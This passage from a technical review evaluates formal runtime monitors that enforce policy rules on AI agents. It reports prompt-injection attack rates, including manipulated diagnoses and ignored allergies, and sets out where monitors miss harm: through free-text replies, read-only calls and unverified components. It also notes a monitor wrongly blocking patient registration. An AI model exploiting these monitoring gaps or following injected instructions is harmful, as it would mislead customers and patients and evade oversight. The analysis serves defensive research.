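| Retail, Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 35% | 32% |

They conclude that the loop needs a strong model, and the operations results support this. Qwen3 did better in one set of runs without a guard than with Sonnet's rules, so those rules may not have helped it at all. In retail, however, Sonnet's rules did about as well as Opus's. These figures measure the translation only indirectly, because an agent can fail a task even when the rules are perfect, or pass one despite faulty rules.

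### Rules that people have checked

He and colleagues used a model only for the first draft of Soteria's rules. They then checked each policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. The review missed some errors, which were found only in the later audit.

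Three of the published formulas still seem weaker than the rules they represent:

- **Compensation.** The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in both cases, so an agent could pay double for a delay.
- **Insured cancellations.** The formula allows any customer with insurance to cancel. A sample plan in the same paper also requires a reason related to health or the weather.
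- **Refunds.** The formula accepts any payment method in the customer's profile. It would therefore allow the forbidden refund of the $989.70 tablet to the customer's Mastercard, although the return tool might reject the call itself.

Soteria's 100% conformance therefore means that no agent broke these formulas, which is a weaker result than never breaking the written policy.

LeanGuard's rules for τ²-bench also began as a model's draft that people reviewed and corrected. The 45 rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. That is only about 13 lines per rule, although Mondl and colleagues consider languages such as Lean cumbersome because they require so much detail. LeanGuard's rule for returns did capture the refund policy, and it blocked the refunds to the wrong payment method described earlier. The two teams therefore produced different refund rules from the same retail policy.

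LeanGuard also shows that an overly strict system can be easy to notice. In the medical part of its prompt-injection tests, the monitor blocked patient registration. This was its first intervention in 992 ordinary tasks that agents completed without the monitor but failed with it.

### Translating the same rule twice

Differences between independent translations can reveal errors before any agent runs. If φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> are two translations of one rule, an SMT solver can search for a case in which exactly one of them holds:

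$$(\varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2)\ \vee\ (\neg\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2).$$

Suppose a policy allows cancellation "within 24 hours", and the translations are `hrs <= 24` and `hrs < 24`. The solver returns `hrs = 24`, where the two disagree, and a person can then decide whether a customer may cancel exactly 24 hours after booking. For the two retail policies, the solver would return a case in which the refund goes to a card that is in the customer's profile but wasn't used to pay for the order.

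*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea to medical-device software, where developers usually have no correct formal version to compare with. Its system, VERIMED, samples several translations of each requirement and checks whether they agree. Disagreement can reveal that the requirement is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation when the same model produces every sample, since it may make the same mistake each time. The study found that concrete counterexamples from the solver were the most useful feedback for repairs.

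A person can review formal rules more easily if each comes with a plain-language version. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are based on a method in which a model translates a written policy into the input language of SMT solvers and keeps a plain-language version of each rule alongside the formula. VERAFI, a system for financial agents, puts both versions into the agent's prompt as guidance but does not check the output against them, so it does not enforce the rules.

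### What remains trusted when the rules are right

Applying even a perfect refund rule requires knowing how the customer paid, what the return tool does, and whether the customer agreed. Each of these facts comes from a component that the proofs about the rules do not cover.

**The database adapter** is the code that reads the shop's records and passes facts to the monitor. LeanGuard relies on the adapter and ignores claims in messages and tool outputs. It blocked 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. These faults caused errors, so the monitor refused the calls. If the adapter reported the wrong payment method in a valid format, there would be no error, and the monitor would not detect the mistake.

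**Tool contracts** describe what each tool requires and does. Sankar and colleagues wrote and reviewed 199 of them for the prompt-injection tests. If a contract describes a tool as read-only when it also changes a record, the monitor will apply the wrong rules. Some tools have no useful contract because their effect depends on free text. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls whose effects it could not determine, and almost half were general shell commands.

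**The labelling model** turns free text into facts for MENTOR. The choice of labeller mattered greatly in the *Sneaky Sasquatch* domain. Qwen3 8B passed 80% of the tasks in all three attempts with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but between 2% and 7% with any of five open-weight models, which was far worse than with no guard at all. In retail, the choice made little difference. Anand and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GPT-4.1's labels, and with it Qwen3 passed 68% of the *Sneaky Sasquatch* tasks.

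**The record of consent** shows that the customer approved an action. None of Soteria's 57 airline and retail formulas mentions the customer's confirmation, and in Agent-C the agent's own model records it. LeanGuard is stricter. Each confirmation applies to one action with particular arguments and a particular database state, so approval of a $20 charge doesn't cover a $200 one. The agent can use each confirmation only once. LeanGuard's proof covers how these records are used but not how they are created. In the experiments, a model created them and sometimes got them wrong. A real shop could remove the model from this step by showing the customer the exact action and a button to approve it.

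### Rules about what the agent tells people

Some rules cannot be written as conditions on tool calls. Suppose two agents look up the same $80 bill and make no other calls. One tells the customer the correct amount, and the other says $180 is due. Their tool-call traces are identical, so any formula about the trace accepts both or rejects both. Rules that require honest advice, accurate explanations of company policy or a sound medical diagnosis have the same problem, because compliance depends on what the agent says in its reply.

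LeanGuard's prompt-injection tests show how much harm can pass through an agent's replies. In customer service and travel, some attacks count as successful because of the agent's written answer alone. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of conversations without a monitor and 30.2% with one, a far smaller drop than LeanGuard achieved against direct attacks overall.

The medical results show the same divide. The table gives the success rates of direct attacks.

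| Aim of the attack | No monitor | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Order excessive tests | 41.4% | 0% |
| Order high-cost tests | 52.9% | 0% |
| Manipulate a diagnosis | 53.0% | 25.5% |
| Ignore an allergy | 57.5% | 26.4% |
| Recommend an expensive drug | 61.7% | 37.0% |

An agent has to make a tool call to order a test, but it can give a false diagnosis or ignore an allergy in its reply. The refusal to register patients also disrupted most of the attacks, which complicates the comparison.

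LeanGuard failed to stop 289 attacks. The agent made no permitted tool call in 158 of them and only read data in the other 131. Of the 289, 40 made the agent misrepresent company policy, and 26 made it ask travellers for payment details.

A monitor can check some of these rules if the developer turns part of the reply into a tool call. For example, the agent could be allowed to send bills only through a tool with a field for the amount, which the monitor could compare with the database. The agent could still contradict the bill in its next message unless the developer also restricted its free text. Advice about which product suits a customer has no database value to compare with, so a person or another language model has to judge it.
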